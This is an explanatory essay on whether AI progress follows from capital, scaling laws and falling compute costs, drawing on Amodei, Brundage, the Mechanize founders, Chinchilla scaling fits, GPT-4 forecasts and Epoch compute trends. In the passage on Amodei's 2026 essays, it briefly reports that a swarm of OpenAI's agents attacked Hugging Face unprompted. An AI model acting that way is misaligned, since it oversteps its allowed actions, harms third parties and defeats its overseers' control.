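# Does AI progress follow from capital, falling costs and scale, so that any capable team would reach the same milestones?

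## The claim and its premises

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved at a fairly regular pace for about a decade, and one school of thought attributes this to economics. On this view, investors supply money because they expect large returns, developers spend it on computing power, more computing power yields better models, and the price of any given level of performance keeps falling. Individual companies then matter little, because if one of them had never existed, another well-funded group would have reached the same results at nearly the same time. If the view is right, no country can monopolize advanced AI for long, and a company that holds back on its own mostly leaves the work to a competitor.

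### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is one whose general performance is at or near the best available at the time. Most are language models, which are a kind of neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers (parameters) instead of rules a programmer wrote.

Developers train such a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the first and longest, the model learns to predict text. As Miles Brundage describes it in *The Real Lesson of DeepSeek's R1* (2025), the network tries to complete billions of sentences, billions of times, and the training process changes the parameters slightly after each mistake. The model learns grammar, facts about the world and some rudimentary reasoning because they all help it guess the next word.

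Reinforcement learning (RL) comes second. The model tries tasks, a grading program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model towards those that scored well. Mathematics and programming suit this method because a computer can check the answer. Mechanize, a company that sells such tasks to AI laboratories, describes them as simulated work in which the model has to add a feature to a program or find a bug, and its grade is the reward. Over many attempts, models learn to break a problem into parts and check their own work. A reasoning model is a language model trained with RL to work through a problem in many written steps before it answers. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a preview of its reasoning model o1 in September 2024. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, followed with R1 in January 2025. Much of the writing that states the economic view most plainly was a response to R1.

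Compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) needed to train or run a model. It grows with the size of the model and with the amount of text or the number of attempts the model learns from. Compute costs money because the operations run on specialised chips, which developers must buy or rent, house and power. Dario Amodei's January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* put the cost of 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips at about $1 billion, or about $20,000 each. A developer also needs many more chips than its best-known model used, for experiments and for runs that fail. This is why the figures given for DeepSeek differ so much. The company put the cost of training V3, the pretrained model underneath R1, at about $6 million, while press reports attributed to it a stock of 50,000 Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion by Amodei's estimate.

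Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A milestone is a stated level of capability on a stated test, reached at a known date. Two teams can reach the same milestone with products that customers would not treat as the same, because benchmark scores leave out many differences between models. Amodei granted that V3 came close to the best American models on some important tasks, but he found his own company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet much better at real-world coding, and he called the numbers behind such comparisons a crude average.

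An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. R1 is open-weight and o1 is not. This matters for claims about which teams can reach a milestone, because a company that downloads a model has its capability without having shown that it could train one.

### Three statements of the view

Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI and co-wrote the 2020 paper on scaling laws, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in a commentary also titled *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. Amodei's essay explains AI progress through three "dynamics".

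The first is the scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, data and training compute. Amodei illustrated the idea with invented numbers. In his example, a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points.

His next dynamic is a shift of that curve. Engineers keep finding better methods, and each has a compute multiplier, the factor by which it reduces the compute needed for a given performance. Amodei wrote that every frontier company regularly finds small multipliers (about 1.2), sometimes medium ones (about 2) and once in a while very large ones (about 10). The relation is easy to write down. Let S be the money spent on a training run, p the price of one operation and M the product of all the multipliers found so far. The run then performs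 like one with

E = M × S / p

operations under the old methods. In Amodei's illustration the score in percent is 20 + 20 × log₁₀(E/E₁), where E₁ is what $1 million bought at the start. If M doubles, a developer can have the 40% model for $5 million instead of $10 million. It can also go on spending $10 million and get a model that scores about 46%. Amodei's view is that companies do the latter and then raise their spending as well, because a more intelligent system is worth so much to them. He guessed that methods were improving by a factor of about 4 a year, against the 1.68 that his team had published in 2020.

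The last premise is a change in what developers scale. From 2020 to 2023 they mainly enlarged pretraining, and in 2024 they began to scale RL on top of it. Spending on RL was still so small that raising it from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains, and any company with a strong pretrained model could afford to build a good reasoning model. Amodei judged that R1 essentially replicated o1 and, by a separate calculation, that V3's low cost was roughly in line with the trend. But he expected the period when many companies could build such models to be brief, because once RL budgets reached hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, only companies with enough chips could compete.

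Anthropic sells frontier models in competition with DeepSeek, and Amodei wrote the essay to defend American export controls on chips, which hold back Chinese competitors. Presenting a cheap Chinese model as an expected point on a known curve served both aims. Willison also observed that the essay never mentions DeepSeek's open weights, which set the company apart from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's financial stake has since grown, as it has confidentially filed draft papers for a public share offering, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. None of this refutes Amodei, who knows the cost of training first hand, but it does mean that outsiders have to take some of his figures on trust. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, he said only that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

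Brundage argues that scale and skill are enough to build AI that matches and then exceeds human abilities. By scale he means millions to billions of dollars' worth of computing resources and data, and by skill he means dozens to hundreds of very good scientists and engineers. At OpenAI he watched other companies match each advance within a few years at most, and typically within months. They used broadly similar and fairly simple methods, and they usually paid much less than OpenAI had because researchers around the world had published so many of the techniques. He concludes that there is no secret ingredient with which the United States could keep a monopoly. He compares the situation to Sputnik, which he reads as proof that a fairly advanced country could reach orbit if it made a serious effort, not that the Soviet Union was superior overall. He allows one exception: if automated engineers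 set off an "intelligence explosion", the leader might end up with dramatically better models than China's.

Brundage is a good witness, but he lists no cases with dates, and he wrote in a preface that some of his claims needed more evidence. He had no product to sell, and on leaving OpenAI he had said that he wanted to be more independent and "less biased", as Quartz reported. His interest is in policy. The essay recommends that the United States enforce its chip controls and also learn to cooperate with China on safety, advice that makes most sense if China cannot be shut out. A year later he founded a nonprofit institute that campaigns for outside audits of frontier models, according to Fortune (2026), and the case for auditing every developer is also stronger if many developers can build such systems.

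Mechanize founders Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil make the most sweeping version of the claim in *The future of AI is already written* (October 2025). They argue that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever anyone now chooses. They compare civilisation to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but not stop it from reaching the valley floor. In their view, each invention depends on earlier ones and tends to follow soon after those are in place. Their evidence is mostly historical, such as the two telephone patent filings made on the same day, 14 February 1876. They limit the claim to technologies that give adopters quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, and they count AI that replaces human workers entirely as one of these.

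Their commercial interest is the most obvious. In *Announcing Mechanize Inc* (2025), Barnett and colleagues said the company aimed to automate the whole economy and put the size of the market at the world's total wages, around $60 trillion a year. The later essay ends by recruiting engineers who want to "accelerate the inevitable". People uneasy about automating others' jobs will find it easier to join if they believe the jobs will disappear anyway. The three also know the quantitative evidence well, since they came from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies what drives AI progress and that Besiroglu co-founded, as Fortune reported. Oddly, they use almost none of that evidence in the essay. Their one example from AI is GPT-4. They estimate from Nvidia's revenue that enough compute for such a model first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

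### The argument in five premises

None of these authors sets out the whole argument. Put together from all three texts, it runs as follows.

1. Investors expect large returns from more capable AI, and so they supply capital.
2. Developers can turn capital into compute, and compute into capability at a known rate.
3. The cost of a given capability falls steadily.
4. When progress needs a new form of scaling, any team with good base models (pretrained models, before RL) finds it.
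5. The know-how is common to the field or soon becomes so.

Therefore any capable team with capital reaches similar milestones at about the same time.

The premise about capital concerns expectations, which can far exceed revenue. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf's critique of Amodei's recent proposals, mentions that Anthropic has been citing a total market of $30 trillion. A figure like that can attract investment for years before anyone learns whether it was right. The trend in AI therefore also depends on investors' mood, which scaling laws don't describe.

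Capital must first buy compute, which must then produce capability. Amodei's own essay casts doubt on the first step. His policy argument is that a government can stop a rich and skilled rival from buying chips. He thought that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and that only well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting that many chips. So "any capable team with capital" can only mean teams that their own and other governments allow to buy the hardware. The second step, from compute to capability, can be tested by measurement.

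Amodei and Brundage agree that costs are falling but disagree about why. Amodei describes companies that each discover efficiencies for themselves, and he wrote that American developers would soon match DeepSeek's savings without copying DeepSeek. In Brundage's account, latecomers save money because they can read what the pioneers and everyone else have published. The difference matters because if followers spend less because somebody went first, their success is weak evidence that the field could have done without the pioneer.

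The premise about new forms of scaling has the least support. Amodei shows at most that several companies could build reasoning models cheaply during a particular few months, after OpenAI had already released one. Repeating a success is easier than betting on an untested method, if only because the follower knows it can be done. Barnett and colleagues would answer that inventions come soon after their prerequisites, but this is a generalisation from the history of technology and is only as strong as the historical evidence. If new forms of scaling turn out to depend on rare ideas, the dates of milestones would depend on who has those ideas and when.

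Know-how can become common in several ways. Researchers publish their work or change employers, and companies release open-weight models. A developer can also train one model on the outputs of another, which is called distillation. Amodei declined to take a position on reports that DeepSeek had done this with Western models. Finally, a second team can work out the method independently, which is the only one of these routes that doesn't depend on the first team.

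### Predictable, replaceable, unavoidable

People who accept the conclusion often mean different things by it. Some mean that the trend is predictable enough for an outsider to forecast roughly what models will be able to do. Others mean that each developer is replaceable, so the field would reach the milestone at about the same time without any one of them. Still others mean that the outcome is unavoidable, whatever companies, voters and governments decide.

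A railway example shows that predictable progress, replaceable builders and an inevitable outcome are separate claims. Suppose one company holds the only licence to build a 500-kilometre line to the coast, and lays 100 kilometres a year. Anybody can predict that the line will reach the coast in five years, but if the company goes bankrupt, construction stops because no one else may build it. If parliament instead licenses ten builders, any of which could take over from another, no single builder is necessary. Parliament can still withdraw all ten licences or send the line to a different port.

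AI scaling laws can forecast capability only for a given amount of compute. To predict the year a milestone will be reached, a forecaster must also predict how much developers will spend and what chips will cost. Two stronger claims need evidence that a trend line cannot supply, however well it fits. The first is that a team is replaceable, which requires at least one other team with the money, chips and knowledge to reach the same milestone after only a short delay. The second is that the milestone is unavoidable, which also requires that nobody can cut off the capital or chips for everyone at once.

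In his 2026 writing, Amodei holds that developers are replaceable but that some things can still be changed. In January, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the creation of powerful AI was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor", and that if one company did not build it, others would do so nearly as fast. He called the idea of stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, untenable. The most he thought possible was a slight moderation, in which denying chips to autocracies would give democracies a lead of a few years that they could use to work more carefully.

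By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei was asking the industry to slow the rate at which it improves its models. He gave two reasons: AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. This was a considerable change from January, but he still believed that others would build what Anthropic did not, and his plan rests on that belief. The only step Anthropic committed to taking alone was admitting outside evaluators. Amodei left limits on speed to coordination among companies and governments, as one would expect if no single company's restraint could do much. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still called a halt infeasible and undesirable,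 and insisted that the size of the risks depends on the choices of those who build AI and of the societies that govern it.

Karpf goes further and denies that anything about the future of AI is inevitable. He accepts that emerging technologies follow money, but argues that regulation can redirect them by changing what is profitable. Barnett and colleagues treat the premise about capital as a reason for resignation, while Karpf treats it as the place to intervene. Luke Drago, who answered the Mechanize essay in *Technocalvinism* (2025), also rejects total determinism and thinks that people can favour some technologies over others.

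Fisher and Severini argue in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that the prominent debates about AI's future are at bottom subjective, philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change. That seems fair for the claim that the outcome is unavoidable, since one side can read a ban that lasted thirty years as a success and the other can read it as a delay. It seems too pessimistic for the other two claims, which evidence can help settle because we can measure a forecast's error and check when a follower released its model.

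### What counts as a capable team

The word "capable" in "any capable team" can make the conclusion true by definition. If a well-funded laboratory tries to reach a milestone and fails, a defender of the view can reply that the laboratory was not capable. If defenders give that reply to every failure, no evidence can count against the claim, and it predicts nothing. They can reinterpret "good base models" and "about the same time" in the same way.

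When people call an event inevitable only after it has happened, that is weak evidence that it was, much weaker than a forecast made beforehand. About a week after R1 appeared, the former Microsoft manager Steven Sinofsky wrote in a Hardcore Software post, *DeepSeek Has Been Inevitable and Here's Why (History Tells Us)*, that DeepSeek "was certain to happen" and that the only unknown was who would do it. He argued that in the history of computing, expensive approaches built on ever larger machines give way to cheap ones built on many small machines. Amodei, writing at about the same time, also found DeepSeek's result unsurprising, but he expected the savings to go straight into even larger training runs. Both found the same event predictable, but on opposing theories, and Sinofsky admitted that his own reaction was "all confirmation bias".

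Brundage's observation that other companies always matched OpenAI supports the claim that someone catches up, which is much weaker than the claim that any capable team does. The observation leaves out companies that tried and fell short, so it can't be used to work out a success rate. A developer is replaceable if there is one competent successor, but a single well-equipped team that fails counts against the claim that capable teams are interchangeable.

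The claim would be circular if teams counted as capable because they reached the milestone, so skill has to be judged by other evidence. A capable team is one with the skill to run large training projects, as shown by evidence available beforehand: a completed large training run with results in line with the compute it used, methods that other groups had reproduced, or senior staff who had run such projects elsewhere. Money and chips are assessed separately, so a skilled group without hardware still counts as capable. Every capable team that attempts the milestone is counted, whether or not it succeeds, and anyone can check how many months after the first team each later one reached the same benchmark.

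DeepSeek passes this test for reasoning models, which is one case in favour of the claim. It had shown its skill independently by releasing V3 about a month before R1, and R1 came some four months after the preview of o1. Counting V3 itself as a case would require evidence of the team's skill from before V3. A laboratory with a similar record and enough chips that tried for the milestone and missed it by years would be a case against the claim. A laboratory that never tried would not count either way, because its absence would reflect a decision about what to work on.

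## How spending becomes capability

A team's earlier training runs show skill if the results were in line with the compute used. Judging this requires knowing what results to expect from that compute. Researchers have a formula that works well for predicting loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. They have several formulas for predicting scores on useful tasks, but none works every time.

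### The scaling law with numbers in it

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss measures how poor these predictions are, so a lower loss is better. It is the average of −ln p over a large amount of text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

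Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know for certain how a sentence will continue. The next term shrinks as the model grows, and the last shrinks as it trains on more text. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

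Training compute, C, is about 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

The table applies the formula to two real models and a hypothetical one. Gopher was a large model from 2021. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with a similar amount of compute, to test their conclusion that Gopher was too large for the amount of text it was trained on. The hypothetical model, in the last row, uses ten times Chinchilla's compute, with the increase split equally between size and text.

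| | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Chinchilla with 10× compute | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 0.056 | 0.118 | 1.86 |

Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 0.07, or less than 4%. The model's typical (geometric mean) probability for the correct next token rises from 14.4% to 15.5%, and under the formula it cannot exceed 18.5% for a model of any size. Yet small differences in loss can accompany large differences in usefulness. Gopher's and Chinchilla's losses differ by only about 0.06 under the formula, but Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, over 7 points higher than Gopher.

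Returns diminish at a steady rate. If a developer always splits the budget in the best way, the part of the loss above E shrinks in proportion to C^−0.154, a figure that *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) derives from the two exponents. Each tenfold increase in compute then removes about 30% of what is left, and halving it takes about 90 times the compute. In the same paper's survey of other work, nearly all studies that leave out the floor E get an exponent of about 0.05 for the total loss, which means that ten times the compute would cut the loss by about 11%. The two curves give similar predictions within the range that experiments have covered, but very different ones far beyond it.

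Developers were slow to learn how to divide compute between model size and training text. The 2020 paper that Amodei co-wrote had advised a developer with ten times more compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues later recommended increasing each about 3.2 times. They attributed much of the earlier error to experiments that used settings suited to long training runs, which made short runs look worse than they were. In the meantime, the makers of GPT-3, Gopher, Jurassic-1 and Megatron-Turing NLG had all trained very large models on roughly 300 billion tokens. Several rich developers had made the same expensive mistake, which fits the premise that know-how is common to the field but fits poorly with the premise that capital becomes capability at a known rate.

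The published constants were also wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 data points from one of the paper's graphs and refitted the formula. (Three of the four researchers later founded Mechanize.) They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, which the original team confirmed, and that rounding the exponents had worsened the fit further. The reported margins of error were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The new fit has E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. With these values, the loss in the example falls from 1.97 to 1.92, just under 3%.

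The old constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself used 20. The corrected constants remove this inconsistency by also giving about 20. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), later work has shown this ratio to be robust. Developers now often exceed it on purpose. Meta trained its Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,875 per parameter. Training a small model this way is more expensive than the cheapest way to reach the same loss, but the model costs less each time someone uses it, so it can be more profitable for a developer with many users.

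### Forecasting GPT-4

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began, without using partial results. OpenAI trained smaller models in the same way, each with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a curve to their losses, with a floor like E above. It measured loss on its own codebase, which it had kept out of the training data. The curve closely matched GPT-4's final loss.

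OpenAI then tried to forecast something closer to a useful skill, how often GPT-4's attempts at short programming problems from the HumanEval benchmark would succeed. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI recorded predictions based on models with at most 1/1,000 of the compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. It published the graph for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate, and reported that its predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

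OpenAI made its prediction in advance and could have been wrong, so the result is better evidence than any explanation offered after the event. But the company chose which graphs to print and kept the model's size and compute secret, so outsiders cannot repeat the exercise. According to the report, achieving this predictability took a large part of the project. OpenAI had to develop software and training methods that behave the same way at every scale, because a developer can't keep adjusting such an expensive run by trial and error. As a result, OpenAI knew how much a given amount of compute would reduce the model's loss. A team with the same money and worse engineering would presumably have achieved a smaller reduction with the same compute, and might not have known how large to expect it to be.

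### From loss to test scores

A smooth fall in loss can produce a jump in a test score. Suppose a task needs 20 correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 50% of the time almost never succeeds. At 80% per step it succeeds in about 1% of attempts, at 90% in 12%, and at 95% in 36%. A researcher with only the weaker models would see scores near zero and have no trend to extrapolate. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on some tasks begins to improve only once the loss falls below a threshold. Loss is also an average over all kinds of text, so it can fall when a model gets better at predicting news stories but no better at arithmetic.

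Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often the second step, predicting task scores from loss, works. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores changed linearly with a standard transformation of the loss on 18 (39%). On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to interpret or showed no trend.

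The result also depended on the details of the experiment. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used, and three showed different trends between the groups. One was CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, where the scores followed a clean curve in one group's experiments and went up and down in the other's. Changing the text used to measure the loss could also reverse which of two training datasets looked better.

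The 39% does not measure how often forecasts for frontier models succeed. The study tested only one shape of curve, and a sudden jump may follow a different shape that is predictable in principle. The comparison between the two groups also relied partly on models with at most a billion parameters, some of which covered too narrow a range of loss to reveal a trend. Lourie and colleagues do establish that a forecaster has to demonstrate a stable relation for each task before relying on it.

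Researchers at Apple are more optimistic. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, leave loss out altogether and relate the score directly to compute:

−ln Q = A/C^α

Q is the share of correct answers, adjusted for guessing, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. The researchers ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted the curve to the smaller runs and used it to predict scores on 12 benchmarks at up to 6.7 times the compute. The average error was 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K. They attribute earlier failures to the two-step method, in which an error in predicting the loss carries over into the predicted score.

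They succeeded under limited conditions. All the models shared one training recipe, and the fit excluded results less than 5 points above chance, the range where a researcher would most need help predicting a sudden jump. A factor of 6.7 is also small compared with the factor of 1,000 in OpenAI's forecast.

The two-step method can work if researchers choose the intermediate measure well. The 2026 paper *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* fits a separate curve for each of 17 selected tasks, using the loss on that task's correct answers instead of the loss on general text. The paper predicted an average score of 0.384 for a model left out of the fit, and the model scored 0.387.

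These experiments mostly follow one team's models, whereas the economic view is about the whole field. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined thousands of open-weight models from many developers. For each level of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed, then checked whether this limit held for models from the next few months. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models above the limit was within 2 percentage points of the expected 2%. On difficult mathematics the limit kept rising, so newer models scored higher with the same pretraining compute, helped by what developers did after pretraining, including RL.

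This is the closest thing to direct evidence for a common exchange rate, but it has limitations. The curve that used compute had an average calibration error of 2.2 points, only modestly better than the 3.6 points for a flat ceiling that ignored it. The test also covered only ranges of compute that the earlier models had already reached, and a ceiling set by the top 2% is a poor guide to what a typical developer would achieve.

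### What it costs to stay on the curve

All of these forecasts take the amount of compute as given, but someone has to pay for it, and the cost has grown very quickly. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, last updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval 4 to 6), with a total increase of about 10,000 times among the five largest models.

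Better chips account for only part of the growth in training compute. The cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year, while the computing performance that a dollar buys has improved by 49% a year since 2023. Multiplied together, these give 5.2-fold growth a year, close to the actual growth in compute, although the figures cover slightly different periods. On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of the growth comes from spending. If spending on the largest training runs stopped rising and chips kept improving at the same rate, a tenfold increase in compute would take nearly six years instead of 17 months.

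The growth rate of spending is itself uncertain. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimate that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models has grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, well below Epoch's later figure of 3.5. Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train in 2025. A run in 2030 would cost about $40 billion if costs grew 2.4 times a year from then, and about $260 billion if they grew 3.5 times.

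Sums like these can only come from customers or from investors who expect customers. The economic view therefore depends on a loop. A better model attracts more paying users. Their payments, and money from investors who expect those payments to keep growing, finance more chips for training the next model. A data centre that draws a gigawatt of power takes about two years to build, so a company that wants the compute in 2028 has to commit to it in 2026, before it knows how good its next model will be or what anyone will pay for it.

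The loop can also run backwards. If a model disappoints, investors may lower their estimate of future revenue, leaving the developer with less money for the training run meant to fix the problem. Scaling laws don't prevent this, because they predict technical measures rather than what customers will pay. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI discontinued even though it had improved about as much as the scaling laws implied.

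### Where the chain bends

Each earlier generation of GPT used about 100 times more training compute than the last, but OpenAI's GPT-5 broke that pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 very likely needed less training compute than GPT-4.5. Had the pattern continued, GPT-5 would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining alone, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer.

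Epoch gives an economic explanation for OpenAI's decision to focus on a model smaller than GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 was expensive, and Josh You of Epoch told Transformer that he believed OpenAI had found it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. Meanwhile, the methods behind reasoning models had made training after pretraining unusually productive. In Epoch's rough illustration, $2 million spent on those methods could replace about $180 million of pretraining. Applying them to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more experiments, data and time, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors.

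The episode supports part of the economic view, because a company moved its money to where the next dollar bought the most. It also shows that training compute is a poor guide to which model is best. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, while the compute used in the very largest runs grew about fivefold a year. Some of the largest models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly beat smaller rivals.

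Total spending still rose. Epoch AI put OpenAI's spending on research and development compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025, but it took these figures from press reports and projections and calls them quite uncertain. Most of the 2024 compute went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

Epoch expected GPT-5 to be an exception and the next generation to return to larger runs, because developers could not keep multiplying their spending on the new methods for much more than a year before it rivalled the cost of pretraining. The supply of chips also limits how fast training runs can grow. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5 times a year since 2024, half the fivefold annual growth of the largest training runs. If both rates continued, and the stock of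 installed chips grew as fast as sales, the largest run's share of the world's AI computing power would double every year. Starting from 1%, that share would reach 100% in less than seven years.

Developers have so far partly eased this squeeze by training for longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2020 to longer runs, and considers runs much longer than a year unlikely. Once runs reach that limit, a developer needs bigger sites or has to link several, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI for GPT-4.5. The largest known data centre in November 2026, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the computing power of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion site to have the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. That would be an increase of about 2.5 times in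 14 months, compared with about 6.5 times if growth continued at 5 times a year.

Epoch still thinks the main trends can continue through 2030. That seems possible if the leading developers acquire a growing share of all chips or use more of their own chips for final training runs. Either way, fewer teams would probably be able to afford a frontier run, making it harder to argue that *any* capable team can keep up.

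### What slower compute growth would do

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay AI progress. It measures capability by time horizon, a statistic from the research organisation METR. A model has a 50% time horizon of one hour if it completes half of the software tasks that take skilled people an hour. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

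Their model has two parts. The horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by M, the accumulated gain from better methods. The gain from methods depends in turn on the compute available for experiments, because researchers have to test ideas to find out which ones work. If training and experiments keep constant shares of the total, the yearly growth rates (in logarithms) are related as follows:

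growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. A larger λ means extra experiments speed up research more, and a larger β means the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster. Since horizon and compute both grew at steady rates in the past, Whitfill and colleagues treat the whole multiplier as constant, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of the horizon.

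Slower growth delays distant milestones the most. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, put the horizon of OpenAI's o1 at 39 minutes. Reaching a horizon of one month of work would take about eight more doublings, or 4.8 years at the 218-day doubling time the study used. At half that growth rate, it would take 9.6 years.

Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's projection of its spending to 2030, as reported in the press. Under that projection, compute grows at roughly the old rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Models would then reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend in compute continued. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. It is longer because models reach that standard later, so more of the progress they still need falls in the period of slower compute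 growth.

As a check, the researchers compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, where the methods stayed nearly the same. After adjusting for differences in level between families and benchmarks, a single slope relating horizon to compute explained 91% of the remaining variation. But the curve flattened somewhat for the largest models, and the researchers did not consider two families decisive evidence.

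The conclusion depends mostly on the assumption about experiments. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute, rather than the number or quality of researchers, limits the discovery of better methods. If human researchers also matter, a company short of chips could hire more people and lose less time. The METR study predicts a similar effect, in which extra investment in methods partly makes up for slower growth in compute. AI systems that do research could make up for more of that slowdown.

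A constant multiplier also fits recent history poorly. Epoch's index of general capability has risen faster since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, even though most leading models in that period used little more training compute than GPT-4. One new method seems to have sped up progress by itself. The projected delays are best read as an estimate of what happens if no comparable method turns up.

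Dated forecasts of AI capability depend heavily on assumptions about spending. The 2029 and 2033 dates come from the same relation between compute and capability, and they are four years apart only because they assume different levels of spending by OpenAI. Predictions that start from a known amount of compute have passed real tests, most convincingly for loss, but forecasts of investment have no comparable record. Five years of growth at the recent rate would give the largest runs about 3,100 times as much compute as today, while flat spending and steadily improving chips would give them about 7 times as much. With the original exponents, the reducible part of the loss would fall by 71% in the first case and 26% in the second. Which of these happens depends on investors, customers, chip makers and governments, and any of them can change course within a year.

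## How fast the cost of a given capability falls

The economic view also assumes that the cost of a given capability falls steadily. Other industries have seen declines of this kind. In 1936 the American aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. Economists now call this pattern Wright's law, or an experience curve: cost falls by a fixed share with each doubling of cumulative output. As a formula,

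cost = K / x^b

where x is the number of units made so far, K is the cost of the first one and b sets the speed of the decline. For Wright's aeroplanes, b is about 0.32.

An experience curve relates cost to how much has been produced, whereas a trend such as "threefold a year" relates it to time. The two match while production grows at a constant rate but diverge when investment slows. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown fivefold a year, or 2.3 doublings. If the compute needed for a given result falls threefold a year, it also falls by 38% per doubling, and past data fit both descriptions equally well. If spending stopped rising, compute would grow only as fast as chips improve, at 49% a year. Under the calendar trend, the compute needed for a given result would still fall threefold a year, but under the experience curve the decline would eventually slow to about 1.3-fold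 a year.

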